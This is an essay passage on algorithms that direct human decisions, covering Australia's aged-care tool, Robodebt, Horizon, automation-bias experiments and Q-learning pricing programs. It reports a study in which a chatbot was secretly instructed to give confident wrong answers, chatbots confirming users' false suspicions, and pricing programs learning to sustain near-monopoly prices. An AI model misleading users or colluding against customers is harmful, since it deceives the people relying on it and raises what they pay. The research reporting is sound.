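The department's main argument is consistency. Pugh told the senators that under the old system, people with similar needs received very different amounts depending on where they lived and who assessed them. About 20–25% of home care packages were at the highest level, but in some jurisdictions the share reached 60%. Clients had also built up A$4 billion in unspent funds, which he took as a sign that some had received more than they needed.

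This argument is serious because an assessor with wide discretion also has power over an older person, who can't inspect the assessor's reasoning any more easily than a formula. Davy answers that applying the same procedure to everyone can still be unfair, particularly when the standard is hidden and some people's needs don't fit its categories. To settle the matter, we would need to know whether the algorithm makes fewer or smaller mistakes than the assessors did.

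The department also insists that the tool is not AI, because it applies fixed rules and does not learn. The national audit office (ANAO) likewise calls it a "rules-based algorithm" in *Aged care single assessment system*. Some broad definitions of AI would still include the tool, but if the department is right, a formula that does not learn or understand anything determines how much help hundreds of thousands of people get at home. The department's argument is a reasonable defence against the charge of handing old people over to AI, but it also implies that a system can direct part of someone's life with little or no intelligence.

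### Complaints, the Ombudsman and the changes so far

Older people can ask the department to review a decision within 28 days. Lauren Liao, in *Aged care assessment tool gets an escalation pathway*, reports 989 such requests between November 2025 and early June 2026, compared with 170 in the whole of 2024–25. The department had finalised 606 of the 989. Reviewers upheld 92 decisions and changed or set aside 132, which is 59% of those 224 decisions. Most of the other finalised requests ended because people withdrew them or had no legal standing.

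People who ask for a review are more likely than others to have a good case. The aged care minister, Sam Rae, expects about half a million assessments this year, so well under 1% of them lead to a request. Nobody knows how many of the other results were wrong, so the share of errors that get corrected is also unknown.

The Commonwealth Ombudsman, who investigates complaints about the federal government, published a report on the tool on 26 October 2026. According to EconoTimes' *Commonwealth Ombudsman Urges Human Override for Aged-Care Decisions* (2026), the report found that the department had administered the system unreasonably and that, without more transparency, the tool was a "technological black box". The department had published information about the classification algorithm on 6 October, but the Ombudsman could not yet say whether outside experts could use it to reproduce the results.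 Because the investigation did not test whether the results were clinically correct or how often people got the wrong one, it supports much stronger criticism of the procedure than of the formula.

The Ombudsman wanted a law letting delegates substitute their own decision when a result is clinically inappropriate or against the older person's interests. The government has not agreed to this, though it accepted six of the ten recommendations, as The Weekly Times' *Minister defends algorithm as watchdog finds unfair outcomes* (2026) reports. The government has legislated a narrower "escalation pathway". From 11 January 2027, an assessor will be able to advise that the tool is unsuitable for someone with a complex condition. If a delegate in the department agrees, the person will get a different, clinically informed assessment.

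Rae rightly calls escalation and override "importantly different". Escalation is for people whose conditions the tool cannot properly assess. An override would also help someone with an ordinary combination of problems whose score is too low. Rae argues that there has always been human oversight because a person carries out every assessment. People do oversee the answers entered into the tool, but assessors have no say over the level it assigns.

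In June the government also created a priority pathway for people with motor neurone disease, after the tool had repeatedly underestimated the urgency of their cases. An opposition bill to restore the override was before the Senate in mid-2026. The government has since announced an independent review of how the tool sets funding levels and priorities, due to report in the first half of 2027.

### Robodebt

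Critics of the tool often compare it to Robodebt, the Australian scheme that used automated calculations between 2015 and 2019 to recover supposed welfare overpayments. Davy thinks the comparison doesn't quite work, because an assessor still interviews each older person, whereas Robodebt sent debt notices without human involvement in individual cases. Robodebt's mathematics was even simpler than the tool's, since the step that caused the harm was a division.

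Welfare payments depended on what a person earned in each fortnight, but the tax office's records often showed only a total for the year. The scheme spread that total evenly over the year's 26 fortnights. Take someone who earned A$13,000 in the first half of a year, or A$1,000 a fortnight, and then lost the job. She claimed benefits for the second half and truthfully reported no income. Averaging gives

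$$\frac{13{,}000}{26} = 500$$

so the program treated her as having earned A$500 in every fortnight, including the 13 in which she earned nothing.

Suppose her benefit falls by 50 cents for every dollar she earns above A$100 a fortnight. The real income tests had more steps, but the principle is the same. An imaginary income of A$500 a fortnight cuts her benefit by A$200 a fortnight, so over 13 fortnights the program calculates a debt of A$2,600, though she owes nothing. The calculation would be right for someone who earned A$500 every fortnight while on benefits, but the yearly total is the same in both cases, so it can't be used to distinguish them.

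The woman could avoid the debt by proving when she had earned the money, perhaps with payslips from several years earlier. If she couldn't find them or never saw the letter, the average, which was the government's own guess, became binding.

In November 2019, in a case brought by Deanna Amato, the Australian government conceded that averaging alone could not establish a debt. In 2020 it began refunding the money it had collected, about A$751 million from roughly 381,000 people. When the Federal Court approved a class action settlement in 2021, Justice Bernard Murphy put the unlawful debts at A$1.763 billion or more, claimed from about 433,000 people. The settlement added A$112 million in compensation, and in September 2025 the government agreed to pay a further A$475 million.

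A royal commission reported on the scheme in 2023. It called the removal of "the human element" a key factor in the harm, in a passage quoted by the Commonwealth Ombudsman's *Automation in the Targeted Compliance Framework*. iTnews' *Robodebt report calls for automated decision-making review body* reports that the commission also described the system as extremely rigid, since coded rules stayed in place until a person changed them. The Ombudsman found that, with the home-care tool, the health department had not followed two of the commission's recommendations, on explaining automated decisions and on auditing them.

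### Horizon and the presumption that computers work

The British Post Office's accounting software, Horizon, got its authority from the law of evidence. Fujitsu supplied the software, and the Post Office introduced it in 1999. Sub-postmasters, the self-employed people who run most local branches, used it to record sales and cash. When Horizon showed a shortfall, the Post Office generally expected them to cover it, and it prosecuted many of them for theft or false accounting. British courts convicted more than 900 people in cases involving Horizon.

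A 1984 law required anyone who relied on a computer record in a criminal trial in England and Wales to show that the computer was working properly. Lawyers found this cumbersome, and Parliament repealed it in 1999. The courts fell back on an older common-law presumption that a machine was working properly unless there was evidence that it wasn't. This is fairly sensible for a speedometer or a breath-testing device, but less so for a large accounting system, which can work perfectly on most days and still lose a particular transaction.

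The prosecution still had to prove guilt beyond reasonable doubt, but it could rely on Horizon's figures unless the defendant produced some evidence of a fault. The records that might have contained that evidence belonged to Fujitsu and the Post Office. In 2010 a jury convicted Seema Misra, a sub-postmistress in Surrey, of stealing about £74,000, although her defence had argued that Horizon was unreliable and had asked for more of its data. She went to prison while pregnant. The Court of Appeal quashed her conviction in 2021, along with those of 38 others.

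A civil case by 555 claimants, led by the former sub-postmaster Alan Bates, overcame the presumption. In December 2019 the High Court found that bugs in Horizon could create false shortfalls and had done so, and that Fujitsu staff could alter branch accounts remotely. Parliament took the very unusual step of quashing most of the remaining convictions by statute in May 2024. In January 2025 the Ministry of Justice began asking for evidence on whether to change the presumption.

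Horizon added up transactions, sometimes wrongly. It did not assess anyone's honesty or produce a score. Prosecutors, juries and judges inferred dishonesty from its totals, under a rule that required them to start by presuming the totals were correct.

### When a score counts as a decision

In private business, often no rule makes a score binding. SCHUFA, Germany's largest credit agency, calculates how likely people are to repay loans and sells the scores to banks, which remain free to lend to whomever they like. After a bank refused a woman a loan, she asked SCHUFA to explain its score and delete data she thought was wrong. SCHUFA gave her the score and a general outline of the method, but withheld the details as a trade secret. It argued that it had made no decision, since the bank had refused the loan.

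The European Union's data protection law gives people a right not to be subject to decisions based solely on automated processing if those decisions seriously affect them. Exceptions include decisions that are necessary for a contract or that the person has explicitly consented to. In *SCHUFA Holding (Scoring)*, case C-634/21, the EU Court of Justice ruled in December 2023 that producing a credit score is itself such a decision if the lender "draws strongly" on it. The German court that referred the case had found that lenders almost always refused applicants with a poor score.

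The judges were worried about a gap in the law. If only the bank's refusal counted as the decision, the customer would have to ask the bank for an explanation, but the bank doesn't know how SCHUFA calculates its scores, and SCHUFA would have no duty to tell her. The ruling fits the distinction between influencing a decision and directing it quite closely, because it considers what happens after the score arrives and gives little weight to who formally signs the refusal. It leaves open how strongly a lender has to rely on a score, and reliance is hard to establish when staff are allowed to depart from the score but seldom do.

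The Court's reading still stands, but the law around it is changing. In a February 2025 case about the credit agency Dun & Bradstreet Austria, the Court added that people can demand a comprehensible account of how a company actually used their data to reach a result. In November 2025 the European Commission proposed letting companies rely on the contract exception even when a human could have made the same decision. This would make more automated decisions lawful without changing what counts as one. By contrast, an EU consumer credit directive due to apply from 20 November 2026 gives borrowers a right to human intervention when a lender assesses them automatically.

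South Africa has had a similar dispute over a monthly grant for people with almost no income. People had to apply online, and automated checks compared their details with government databases and their bank accounts. The bank check could count any deposit as income, so a loan or a one-off gift from a relative might disqualify someone who had no earnings. Applicants who appealed could not submit new evidence of what the money was. In January 2025 the High Court in Pretoria found key parts of this system unconstitutional, and the government appealed.

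### Whether officials kept the power

In all of these cases, people chose the rule and could have withdrawn it. The strongest objection to saying that machines directed anyone here is that power only moved from one group of people to another. The Australian Human Rights Commission's *Commissioners welcome Ombudsman probe of automated aged care assessments* (2026) says that responsibility remains with the public institutions that design and implement such systems. Some of the people behind Robodebt have been named and held accountable for it. ACOSS, an Australian welfare body, reports that an official inquiry found 97 breaches of the public service code of conduct by 12 people, including 25 breaches by two former agency heads.

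According to Davy, officials may distance themselves from a hard decision by attributing it to an algorithm, which some scholars call "agency laundering". This is another reason to take the objection seriously, because saying that the tool cut a widow's care may excuse the government that made the tool's result binding.

The objection seems right about who holds power. The home-care tool moved discretion from assessors across the country to the government, which wanted consistent decisions and had a limited budget. The assessor and the older person lost control and the algorithm gained none, while the government kept control and used it to change the law in October. But the tool still directs the funding decision, because the government wants it to. Its result takes effect, and the people in the room cannot correct it.

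The objection fits the other cases less well, because the people at the top often didn't get what they wanted. Ministers expected Robodebt to save money, but it ended in refunds and compensation. They could have avoided this, since government lawyers had warned in 2014 that averaging did not fit the law. The Post Office wanted reliable accounts, but managers who trusted Horizon's figures could not tell a theft from a bug, so they had little control over their own books despite their great power over the sub-postmasters.

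Software may also keep applying a rule after lawmakers withdraw it. In 2022 the Australian Parliament changed the law on cancelling the payments of jobseekers who break their obligations, to give officials discretion over each case. The employment department did not update its processes and systems to reflect the change, and took a long time to notice. Automated processes kept applying the old rule from April 2022 until the department paused the affected cancellations in July 2024. It first told the Commonwealth Ombudsman about a possible problem that December. Stopping the automated cancellations would have been harder if the department had no longer employed anyone who could do the work by hand.

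The people who first saw that something was wrong usually could not fix it. Welfare recipients knew when they had earned their money, and sub-postmasters knew that they hadn't stolen any. It took about four years to end income averaging and about 20 for a court to rule against Horizon, and in both cases the people affected had to sue. The home-care tool has come under formal investigation within its first year, but when senators asked how often delegates had challenged the algorithm's result, department officials could not say.

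## How trust turns a system's advice into the decision

Assessors in Australia's home-care program are not allowed to change the level the algorithm assigns. Most people who get advice from a computer have more freedom. A radiologist can reject the software's reading of a scan, a loan officer can often lend to someone with a poor score, and anybody can ignore a chatbot. In these cases, the system directs the decision only if people stop using that freedom.

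People sometimes follow a system's advice even when lives are at stake. In 2003, at the start of the Iraq War, American soldiers operating Patriot air-defence missiles shot down two friendly aircraft. *A Stable Nuclear Future?* (Horowitz, Scharre and Velez-Green, 2019) reports that the soldiers had the final say over firing both times, but they believed their automated radar, which was wrong. Army investigators found that Patriot crews had a culture of "trusting the system without question".

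### Why people stop overruling a system

Accepting a system's recommendation takes a second, but checking it means redoing some of the work. A clerk who handles 60 claims in an eight-hour day has eight minutes for each. If a proper check takes half an hour, she can check at most 16 claims a day, so she has to accept most recommendations unchecked, however conscientious she is.

A good record also discourages people from overruling a system, often for sound reasons. Suppose a system that answers yes-or-no questions is right 99% of the time, and its reviewer would be right 80% of the time on her own. When they disagree, exactly one of them is right. If their errors are independent, the chance that it is the system is

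$$\frac{0.99 \times 0.20}{0.99 \times 0.20 + 0.01 \times 0.80} \approx 0.96$$

So if the reviewer knows nothing else about the case, she should defer to the system. But the same reasoning applies to every disagreement, and a reviewer who always follows it will never correct the system's mistakes.

She can do better only if she has information that the system lacked or knows which kinds of cases it gets wrong. For example, an official who phones a claimant's employer can catch a false debt that she couldn't detect from the program's total. Such independent information is often missing, partly because institutions buy automated systems to avoid the cost of collecting it.

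Reviewers may also worry about being blamed. Let *q* be the reviewer's estimate of the chance that the system is wrong, *a* the cost to her of accepting a wrong output, and *b* the cost to her of overriding a right one. If she wants to protect herself, she will override only when

$$q > \frac{b}{a+b}$$

If both mistakes are equally bad for her, she overrides whenever she thinks the system is more likely wrong than right. If a bad override is four times as bad for her, because she has put her own name to it, she needs to be more than 80% sure that the system is wrong. If nobody ever blames her for following the computer, *a* is zero and she never overrides. It is hard to say how much blame matters in real offices, but institutions sometimes watch overrides more closely than acceptances, as the Australian health department planned to do with its override button.

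High stakes can also make people less willing to follow a system's advice. In 1983 the Soviet officer Stanislav Petrov was on duty when an early-warning system reported, with the highest confidence, that the United States had launched five missiles. Horowitz and colleagues recount that he put the odds of a real attack at about even and correctly reported a malfunction. Even odds would be a poor reason to overrule a computer about a parking fine, but in Petrov's case acting on a false alarm might have started a nuclear war.

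### Automation bias and justified reliance

Horowitz and Kahn (2023), in *Bending the Automation Bias Curve*, define automation bias as relying on a system more than its reliability warrants, and algorithm aversion as the opposite mistake of rejecting a system's advice despite good evidence for relying on it. Someone who follows a 99% accurate system when it happens to be wrong is biased if she discounted evidence of the error because the output came from a computer, but not merely because the system was wrong.

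A system can direct its users even when it deserves their trust. If a hospital has good reason to accept every reading from an excellent scanner, the readings determine the diagnoses, and no one has shown poor judgement. Critics of automation often conflate whether a system directs a decision with whether people are wrong to let it.

For yes-or-no decisions we can measure what a reviewer contributes. Let *p* be the share of cases the system gets right, *f* the share of its right outputs that the reviewer wrongly overrides, and *c* the correction rate, meaning the share of its wrong outputs that she puts right. Then

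$$\text{final accuracy} = p(1-f) + (1-p)c$$

The first term counts right outputs that she leaves alone, and the second counts wrong outputs that she corrects. With only two possible answers, rejecting a wrong one always produces the right one. The reviewer agrees with the system when she leaves a right output alone or lets a wrong one through, so

$$\text{agreement} = p(1-f) + (1-p)(1-c)$$

Here are three reviewers, each of whom wrongly overrides 2% of right outputs:

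| System accuracy | Correction rate | Final accuracy | Agreement with the system |
|---|---|---|---|
| 90% | 20% | 90.2% | 96.2% |
| 90% | 80% | 96.2% | 90.2% |
| 98% | 90% | 97.8% | 96.2% |

In 1,000 cases, the reviewer in the top row corrects 20 of the system's 100 errors and introduces 18 new ones, a net reduction of two errors. The reviewer in the middle row corrects 80 and also introduces 18, a net reduction of 62. Yet the two reviewers, like the careless and careful drivers with their route planner, look similar to an observer, because they agree with the system 96.2% and 90.2% of the time.

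The reviewer in the bottom row agrees with her system exactly as often as the useless reviewer does, but she catches nine errors out of ten. She agrees so often because her system is seldom wrong. A manager who knows only that staff accept 96.2% of recommendations therefore can't tell whether the staff are alert or have stopped reading.

The formula also shows that a human reviewer raises accuracy only if (1 − *p*)*c* is greater than *pf*. If the system is 90% accurate and she wrongly overrides 2% of its correct outputs, she has to catch more than 18% of its errors to raise accuracy. If the system is 99% accurate and she overrides at the same rate, accuracy falls to 98.0% even if she catches every error. There may still be good reasons to keep her, since the formula counts all errors equally and she might catch the few that would be disastrous.

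### Experiments with planted errors

Experimenters can measure how often people correct wrong advice because they decide in advance which advice will be wrong. In 2023 Thomas Dratsch and colleagues asked 27 radiologists to classify 50 mammograms on the standard scale for suspicious findings, with suggestions that supposedly came from an AI system. The first ten suggestions were right, and 12 of the other 40 were wrong. When the suggestion was right, radiologists at every level of experience chose the correct category about 80% of the time. When it was wrong, the least experienced were correct about 20% of the time, and even the most experienced were correct less than half the time.

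The researchers had fixed the suggestions in advance, so the results depended on the radiologists' beliefs about the system rather than any system's abilities. The large improvements in imaging software since 2023 therefore matter less than they might seem to.

The most detailed recent evidence comes from *Thinking—Fast, Slow, and Artificial* (Shaw and Nave, 2026), which reports three preregistered experiments with 1,372 people. Participants answered seven puzzles that tempt people towards a wrong answer. In a well-known example of this kind of puzzle, a bat and a ball cost $1.10 together, and the bat costs a dollar more than the ball. Asked for the ball's price, most people think of ten cents, but the answer is five. Some participants could consult a chatbot, OpenAI's GPT-4o, on each question. Hidden instructions made it give either the right answer or the tempting wrong one, with a short,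 confident explanation.

In the first experiment, with 359 participants, people with access to the chatbot used it on slightly more than half of the questions. When they did, they followed its right answers 92.7% of the time and its wrong answers 79.8% of the time. People without the chatbot got 45.8% of the questions right. Those who had it scored 71.0% on questions where it was set to be right and 31.5% where it was set to be wrong. People who consulted the chatbot when it was wrong corrected its answer at most about 20% of the time, and probably less, because they typed in their own answers and could replace one wrong number with another.

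Shaw and Nave use the term "cognitive surrender" for adopting a machine's answer with minimal scrutiny and treating it as one's own. The term makes the behaviour sound more foolish than it appears from their results. People with access to a chatbot rigged to be wrong on half of the questions averaged about 51%, compared with about 46% for those without it. The people using it also had no particular reason to suspect that it was rigged.

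More worryingly, people with the chatbot were 77.0% confident in their answers on average, compared with 65.3% for those without it. Confidence did not clearly fall among people who had been given more wrong answers. This suggests that they were poor at noticing bad advice, which is what a reviewer has to do. *AI advice suppresses people's willingness to say "I don't know"* (2026) reports a related effect, which persists even when the advice is wrong and people have an incentive to be accurate.

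To test whether the setting makes a difference, Shaw and Nave gave some of the 485 participants in their second experiment only 30 seconds per question. The time limit made people less accurate but no more willing to accept bad advice. They followed wrong answers 72.3% of the time with the limit and 74.6% without it. This is some evidence against the idea that haste causes deference. It is not a very close test of the clerk's situation, though, because she lacks time to gather evidence, and these puzzles contained everything people needed to solve them.

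In the third experiment, with 450 participants, some people earned 20 cents and a lottery entry for each right answer and learned immediately whether they had been right. They overrode wrong advice 42.3% of the time, compared with 20.0% for the others, and also followed right advice slightly more often. So people can recover some of their judgement when accuracy pays and they quickly learn of their errors. Because Shaw and Nave introduced the money and the feedback together, we can't tell which helped. Even with both, people scored only 45.5% on questions where the chatbot was set to be wrong, whereas people with the same incentives scored 64.2% on a question they answered without a chatbot.

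Wharton Executive Education (2026), which presents this research to managers, describes AI as a third mode of human cognition, as influential in decisions today as intuition and deliberation. The experiments don't really require such a broad theory. They did not include a human adviser, and people might copy a confident friend's answers just as readily. *Anthropomorphism in the age of Large Language Models* (2026) points out that Shaw and Nave also did not test whether human-like cues cause the surrender. In the trust experiment by Colombatto and her colleagues, people who thought a chatbot was conscious were no more willing to take its advice.

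### When people reject good advice

Horowitz and Kahn compared machines with human advisers. They showed 9,000 adults in nine countries pictures of military aircraft and gave them seven or ten seconds to say whether each plane belonged to their own side or to an adversary. In most rounds, participants then received a recommendation from either an AI algorithm or a human analyst and could change their answer. The researchers described the adviser as either thoroughly tested or still in training. The recommendation was right or wrong at random.

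People changed their answers in 23% of the rounds in which they received advice. If right and wrong recommendations were equally common, the advice contradicted people's first answers about half the time, so they switched in slightly under half of the disagreements. They were far from obeying blindly, even though they had been right in only about half of the practice rounds and had little reason to trust their own judgment. They switched most often when the advice came from the well-tested human analyst, but when the adviser was still in training, they switched more often for the AI than for the human.

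Knowing a little about AI seems to make people more deferential than knowing nothing or knowing a lot. The estimated chance of people changing their answer on AI advice was 19% for those least familiar with AI, 29% for those in the middle of the range and 22% for the most familiar. Skill also mattered, as people who had got every practice round right changed their answer on AI advice 18% of the time, compared with over 25% for those who had got every round wrong.

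These figures combine switches to right answers with switches to wrong ones, so they do not measure automation bias directly. The task was also hypothetical, and the participants were members of the public. Horowitz and Kahn reply that relatively junior personnel would do this sort of work and that there is no reason to expect them to judge differently from the public. That conclusion seems hasty, since soldiers have training and commanders, and the Patriot crews learned to trust the system from their own organisation.

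Horowitz and colleagues describe older research that found outright aversion to algorithms. In work by Berkeley Dietvorst, Joseph Simmons and Cade Massey, people preferred a human forecaster to an algorithm even after watching the algorithm do better. People who saw a mistake also lost confidence faster in an algorithm than in a human. Such people have a high *f* in the formula because they reject right answers. A company that worried only about automation bias could make this worse by teaching its staff to distrust all of a system's advice.

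Advice can also improve people's judgement. In an experiment with 3,793 British and American adults, the Behavioural Insights Team's *How does LLM use affect decision-making?* (2025) tested four common errors, including people persisting with a bad project because of what they have already spent on it. Some participants saw no AI advice, some could click for it, some saw it automatically, and some saw advice that encouraged them to reflect. AI reduced some of the errors, but the effect depended on the type of error and the design of the advice.

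It therefore seems unlikely that people have a fixed tendency to obey computers. The same person might ignore a good forecast after seeing one mistake, then accept a bad answer because a chatbot explained it fluently. How people defer seems to depend a good deal on things institutions can change, such as whether anyone later tells a reviewer that she was wrong.

### Advice about one's own life

Unlike a puzzle or an aircraft picture, many of the decisions that shape a life have no right answer, or at least none that anyone can look up. Enock and Margetts report in *Large Language Models in the UK* that British users increasingly turn to AI for personal support and emotional advice.

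*People readily follow personal advice from AI* (Luettgau, Cheung and colleagues, 2025) reports a randomised trial with 2,302 people in Britain, run mostly by researchers at the UK government's AI Security Institute. Most participants spent 20 minutes discussing their health, career or relationships with GPT-4o, while a control group talked to it about hobbies. All of them knew they were talking to an AI, and the researchers told them to treat its advice with caution. Two to three weeks later, 75.6% of those who had discussed personal matters said they had followed the advice. So did 59.5% of the control group, who had also received suggestions from the chatbot.

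People did not become noticeably more careful as the stakes rose. Luettgau and colleagues had AI programs rate how consequential, irreversible and time-consuming each piece of advice was, and more than 60% of participants reported following even high-stakes advice. Among those with the most severe problems, 62% followed the advice. Giving the chatbot personal details about the participant raised the share who followed its advice from 73.6% to 77.7%. This effect is small, but it might grow with a chatbot that remembers hundreds of earlier conversations.

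Following the advice brought people no lasting benefit. Right after the conversation, those who had discussed personal problems felt slightly worse than those who had discussed hobbies, but the difference had disappeared by the follow-up.

The 75.6% is an agreement rate, so it doesn't show how many people let a chatbot run part of their lives. Someone who already meant to take up running, for example, may say that she followed advice to do so. People were somewhat more likely to follow advice that surprised them, though, so the chatbot was probably not just repeating their own plans. A larger problem is that the trial contained almost no bad advice. A filter removed potentially harmful messages, which made up only 0.09% of the total, so we don't know how many people would have rejected them. The participants also reported their own behaviour, and some may have said what they thought the researchers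 wanted to hear.

### What people hand over in ordinary conversations

In *Who's in Charge?*, Sharma, McCain and colleagues (2026) looked at what people do when nobody has set them a task. They analysed 1.5 million conversations with the chatbot Claude from one week in December 2025. Several of the researchers work for Anthropic, the company that makes Claude. To protect privacy, they had AI models read and rate the conversations and summarise common patterns.

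By one definition, a person is disempowered in a situation if she has false beliefs about it, makes value judgements that are not authentically hers, or acts against her values. A conversation has "reality distortion potential" if it could lead someone to false beliefs, for instance when the chatbot confirms a user's suspicion that her colleagues are plotting against her. It has "value judgement distortion potential" if the user leaves moral questions to the chatbot, such as whether her partner is a bad person. It has "action distortion potential" if she leaves it to the chatbot to carry out actions that express her values. For example, some users had Claude write every message to a romantic interest, choose the emojis and decide how many hours to wait before sending, and they apparently sent the messages almost unchanged.

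Severe cases were rare. The researchers found severe reality distortion potential in 0.076% of conversations, or about one in 1,300. Anthropic puts the severe rates at about one in 2,100 for value judgements and one in 6,000 for actions. Moderate and severe cases together made up about 8% of conversations about relationships and lifestyle and about 5% of those about health, but less than 1% of those about software. Sharma and colleagues calculate that at a rate of 0.076%, a chatbot with 100 million conversations a day would have about 76,000 with severe reality distortion potential.

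These figures describe the potential for harm, whether or not any harm occurred. The researchers compare this to seeing a doctor, who knows more than the patient and controls the prescriptions. Every appointment therefore has the potential for disempowerment, but a good doctor acts in the patient's interest. To find actual harm, the researchers looked for signs in the conversations, such as a user who regretted sending a message Claude had written and said "it wasn't me". They found signs that people had adopted or acted on distorted beliefs in 0.048% of conversations, signs of distorted actions in 0.018%, and no signs of distorted value judgements.

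The true rates of harm may well be higher, because someone who regrets a message the next day may never tell the chatbot. But rating errors could also inflate such small numbers. If the AI models wrongly gave a severe rating to four harmless conversations in 10,000, those mistakes would account for about half of the cases of severe reality distortion potential. As their main check, the researchers compared the AI ratings with a human's and found that over 95% came within one level on a four-level scale, which is not precise enough to rule out such errors. They warn against treating the results as high-precision estimates.

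When users rated conversations with a thumbs-up or thumbs-down, they approved of those with moderate or severe potential in any of the three categories more often than average. Approval was below average when there were signs that users had acted against their values, but it stayed high when they seemed to have adopted false beliefs, presumably because they did not know the beliefs were false. The share of rated conversations with moderate or severe potential also grew between late 2024 and late 2025, though the researchers can't say whether the chatbot, its users or the people who leave ratings had changed.

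This creates an awkward incentive for developers, who train chatbots partly on what people prefer. Sharma and colleagues tested a model that Anthropic uses to score answers during training and found that it neither strongly encouraged nor strongly discouraged disempowering replies. A company that trained only on thumbs-up ratings might encourage them more.

### Whether users are giving up control

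People who freely ask a chatbot to decide for them have still let it decide. The users in the study chose to ask what to do and could have closed the window. In its account of the study, Anthropic says that they were "voluntarily ceding" their agency and that Claude did not override it, which seems accurate. Their freedom could be taken as evidence that people remain in charge, but it mainly shows that they could take the decision back, at least as long as they still wanted to and knew how.

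Many users would deny that they had given anything up. In July 2026, ethnographers published a study of 51 people in the United States, Germany and Singapore who used chatbots every day. These users consistently said that AI had given them more agency, and for many of them this outweighed worries about its accuracy. The ethnographers caution that feeling more capable may not bring material gains or lasting ability.

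The two studies conflict less than they might seem to. About 92% of Claude conversations about relationships, and nearly all of those about software, lacked moderate or severe potential for disempowerment, so most daily users could be gaining agency while a minority lose it. People who felt worse for using a chatbot would also be less likely to keep using one daily, and so less likely to be among the 51. Feeling in control is also weak evidence of being in control, since Shaw and Nave's participants became more confident when they used a chatbot that was wrong half the time.

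Still, the users' accounts deserve some weight. Sharma and colleagues judge disempowerment by whether people act on their own values, and a program reading one transcript has much less information about those values than the person does. A shy man who has a chatbot write his messages may be using it to avoid speaking for himself, or it may be helping him say what he means. Researchers would need to interview the same people over months to tell which.

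The studies of Claude and GPT-4o are evidence about trust in general-purpose chatbots, so they cannot show that people would defer as much to a narrow system. Generality probably affects how much people hand over. *Faster Completion, Less Learning* (2026) argues that a calculator takes over only the arithmetic, whereas generative AI can take over the reasoning too. A chatbot can also advise the same person about both her job and her marriage. But people can defer even when the source of advice is not general-purpose. The soldiers who trusted the Patriot's radar gave up a decision about whether to kill someone, and the radiologists deferred to suggestions that the researchers had written in advance.

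## How simple learning systems steer prices and choices

When a driver stops for petrol, software may have set the price, and she can pay it or drive on. Systems like this steer people by changing prices or what appears on a screen, rather than by giving advice. They don't depend on anyone's trust, and the people they affect may not know they exist. Many are built only to make one number as large as possible, such as a shop's profit or the time people spend on an app.

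### Two pricing programs in a simulated market

In *Artificial Intelligence, Algorithmic Pricing, and Collusion* (2020), Calvano, Calzolari and colleagues let pricing programs compete in a simulated market for hundreds of thousands of rounds. The main version has two firms, each selling one product that costs 1 to make. In every round, the two programs each choose one of 15 prices at the same time. The cheaper product sells more, but some customers prefer the more expensive one and some buy nothing.

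If each firm made its best reply to the other's price, both would end up charging about 1.47, the competitive price. A monopolist who owned both products would charge about 1.93. At the monopoly price each firm earns roughly 0.34 a round, compared with 0.22 at the competitive price. But a firm that cuts its price to 1.62 while its rival stays at 1.93 earns 0.41 in that round and leaves the rival with 0.18. Because undercutting is profitable, firms that want to keep prices high usually have to make an agreement, which competition law forbids.

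The programs used Q-learning, a simple method of learning by trial and error. Each program keeps a table with a row for every situation and a column for every price. The situation is just the pair of prices from the previous round, so the table has 15 × 15 = 225 rows and 3,375 entries. The entry Q(*s*, *a*) estimates the total profit, now and later, from charging price *a* in situation *s*. After each round the program updates the one entry it has just used:

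$$Q(s,a) \leftarrow (1-\alpha)\,Q(s,a) + \alpha\left[\pi + \delta \max_{a'} Q(s',a')\right]$$

Here π is the profit from the round, *s*′ is the new situation, and the last term is the highest entry in the new situation's row. The main experiment sets δ, the weight on future profit, to 0.95 and α, the weight on new information, to 0.15. Suppose an entry is 5.00, the program earns 0.30, and the highest entry in the next row is 5.20. The new information is worth 0.30 + 0.95 × 5.20 = 5.24, so the entry rises to 0.85 × 5.00 + 0.15 × 5.24, or about 5.04.

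At first the program picks its prices at random. It does this less often over time, and after a million rounds only about 2% of its picks are random. Otherwise, it charges the price with the highest entry in the current row. Nobody programs it to cooperate, and the two programs can communicate only through their prices.

### How the prices stay high

To measure the result, Calvano and colleagues compared the firms' average profit with the competitive and monopoly profits:

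$$\Delta = \frac{\text{average profit} - \text{competitive profit}}{\text{monopoly profit} - \text{competitive profit}}$$

If the competitive profit is 10, the monopoly profit is 20 and the firms average 18, then Δ is 8/10, or 0.8. The firms have gained 80% of the extra profit a perfect cartel could have earned.

Calvano and colleagues tried 10,000 combinations of learning speed and amount of experimentation, and Δ ranged from 70% to 90%. It was 85% in the main experiment, 64% with three firms and 56% with four. In early experiments with human sellers, unspoken collusion was rare with three sellers and almost unknown with four, though some later experiments found more of it.

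To find out why neither program undercut the other, the researchers forced one of them to cut its price for a single round. The other program then lowered its price too, typically by about 13% if it had been charging 1.78. Both prices gradually climbed back, in most cases within five to seven rounds. More than 95% of the time, the firm that cut its price first ended up worse off than if it had done nothing.

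Economists call this response a punishment, and the update rule could produce it without anyone planning it. A program that happens to cut its price earns extra profit in that round, which raises the entry for the cut. But the cut also leads the other program to charge little, so the best entry in the next row is low. The δ term carries this low value back into the entry for the cut. After enough repetitions, cutting the price has a lower entry than leaving it alone, and the program stops cutting.

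If this explanation is right, the programs should compete harder when they give future profit less weight, and they mostly did. When the researchers lowered that weight, δ, to 0.35, Δ fell to 16%. Programs with no memory of past prices also charged close to the competitive price.

Each simulated owner asks its pricing program only for profit, and customers end up paying nearly what a monopolist would charge. A table of 3,375 numbers is enough to produce this result, so the program doesn't need general intelligence or a concept of a customer.

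### Is it really collusion?

Lopes de Moraes and De Losso (2026), in *Algorithmic Collusion Without Deterrence*, dispute the explanation for the high prices. They trained 1,024 pairs of programs in the same market and found similar high prices and the same reaction to a price cut. Then they stopped the learning and examined the finished tables.

In 960 of the pairs, forcing one program to raise its price set off the same reaction as forcing it to cut its price. This would be an odd way to deter undercutting, although the theory of punishment does not strictly rule it out. In 914 pairs, every possible combination of prices eventually led back to the same outcome, so prices would have recovered from any disturbance.

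Lopes de Moraes and De Losso also calculated the best way to exploit each program and found that it would raise profits by 17.5% on average, although undercutting for a single round usually wasn't profitable. On their account, prices stayed high because neither program had discovered the more profitable strategy.

Calvano and colleagues argued against the idea that prices merely drift back after a disturbance. When they forced a small price cut, both programs cut their prices further before raising them again. This is evidence against the simplest version of the idea, but it doesn't show that undercutting is never profitable, which a stable cartel requires. The newer paper seems to have the stronger argument about deterrence, at least for programs that have stopped learning.

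The dispute matters to lawyers because high prices are not illegal in themselves. *Online Optimization Algorithms in Repeated Price Competition* (2024) points out that algorithms can raise prices above the competitive level without colluding in the strict sense. The dispute matters less to customers, who pay the same high price whichever explanation is right.

### Could it happen in a real market?

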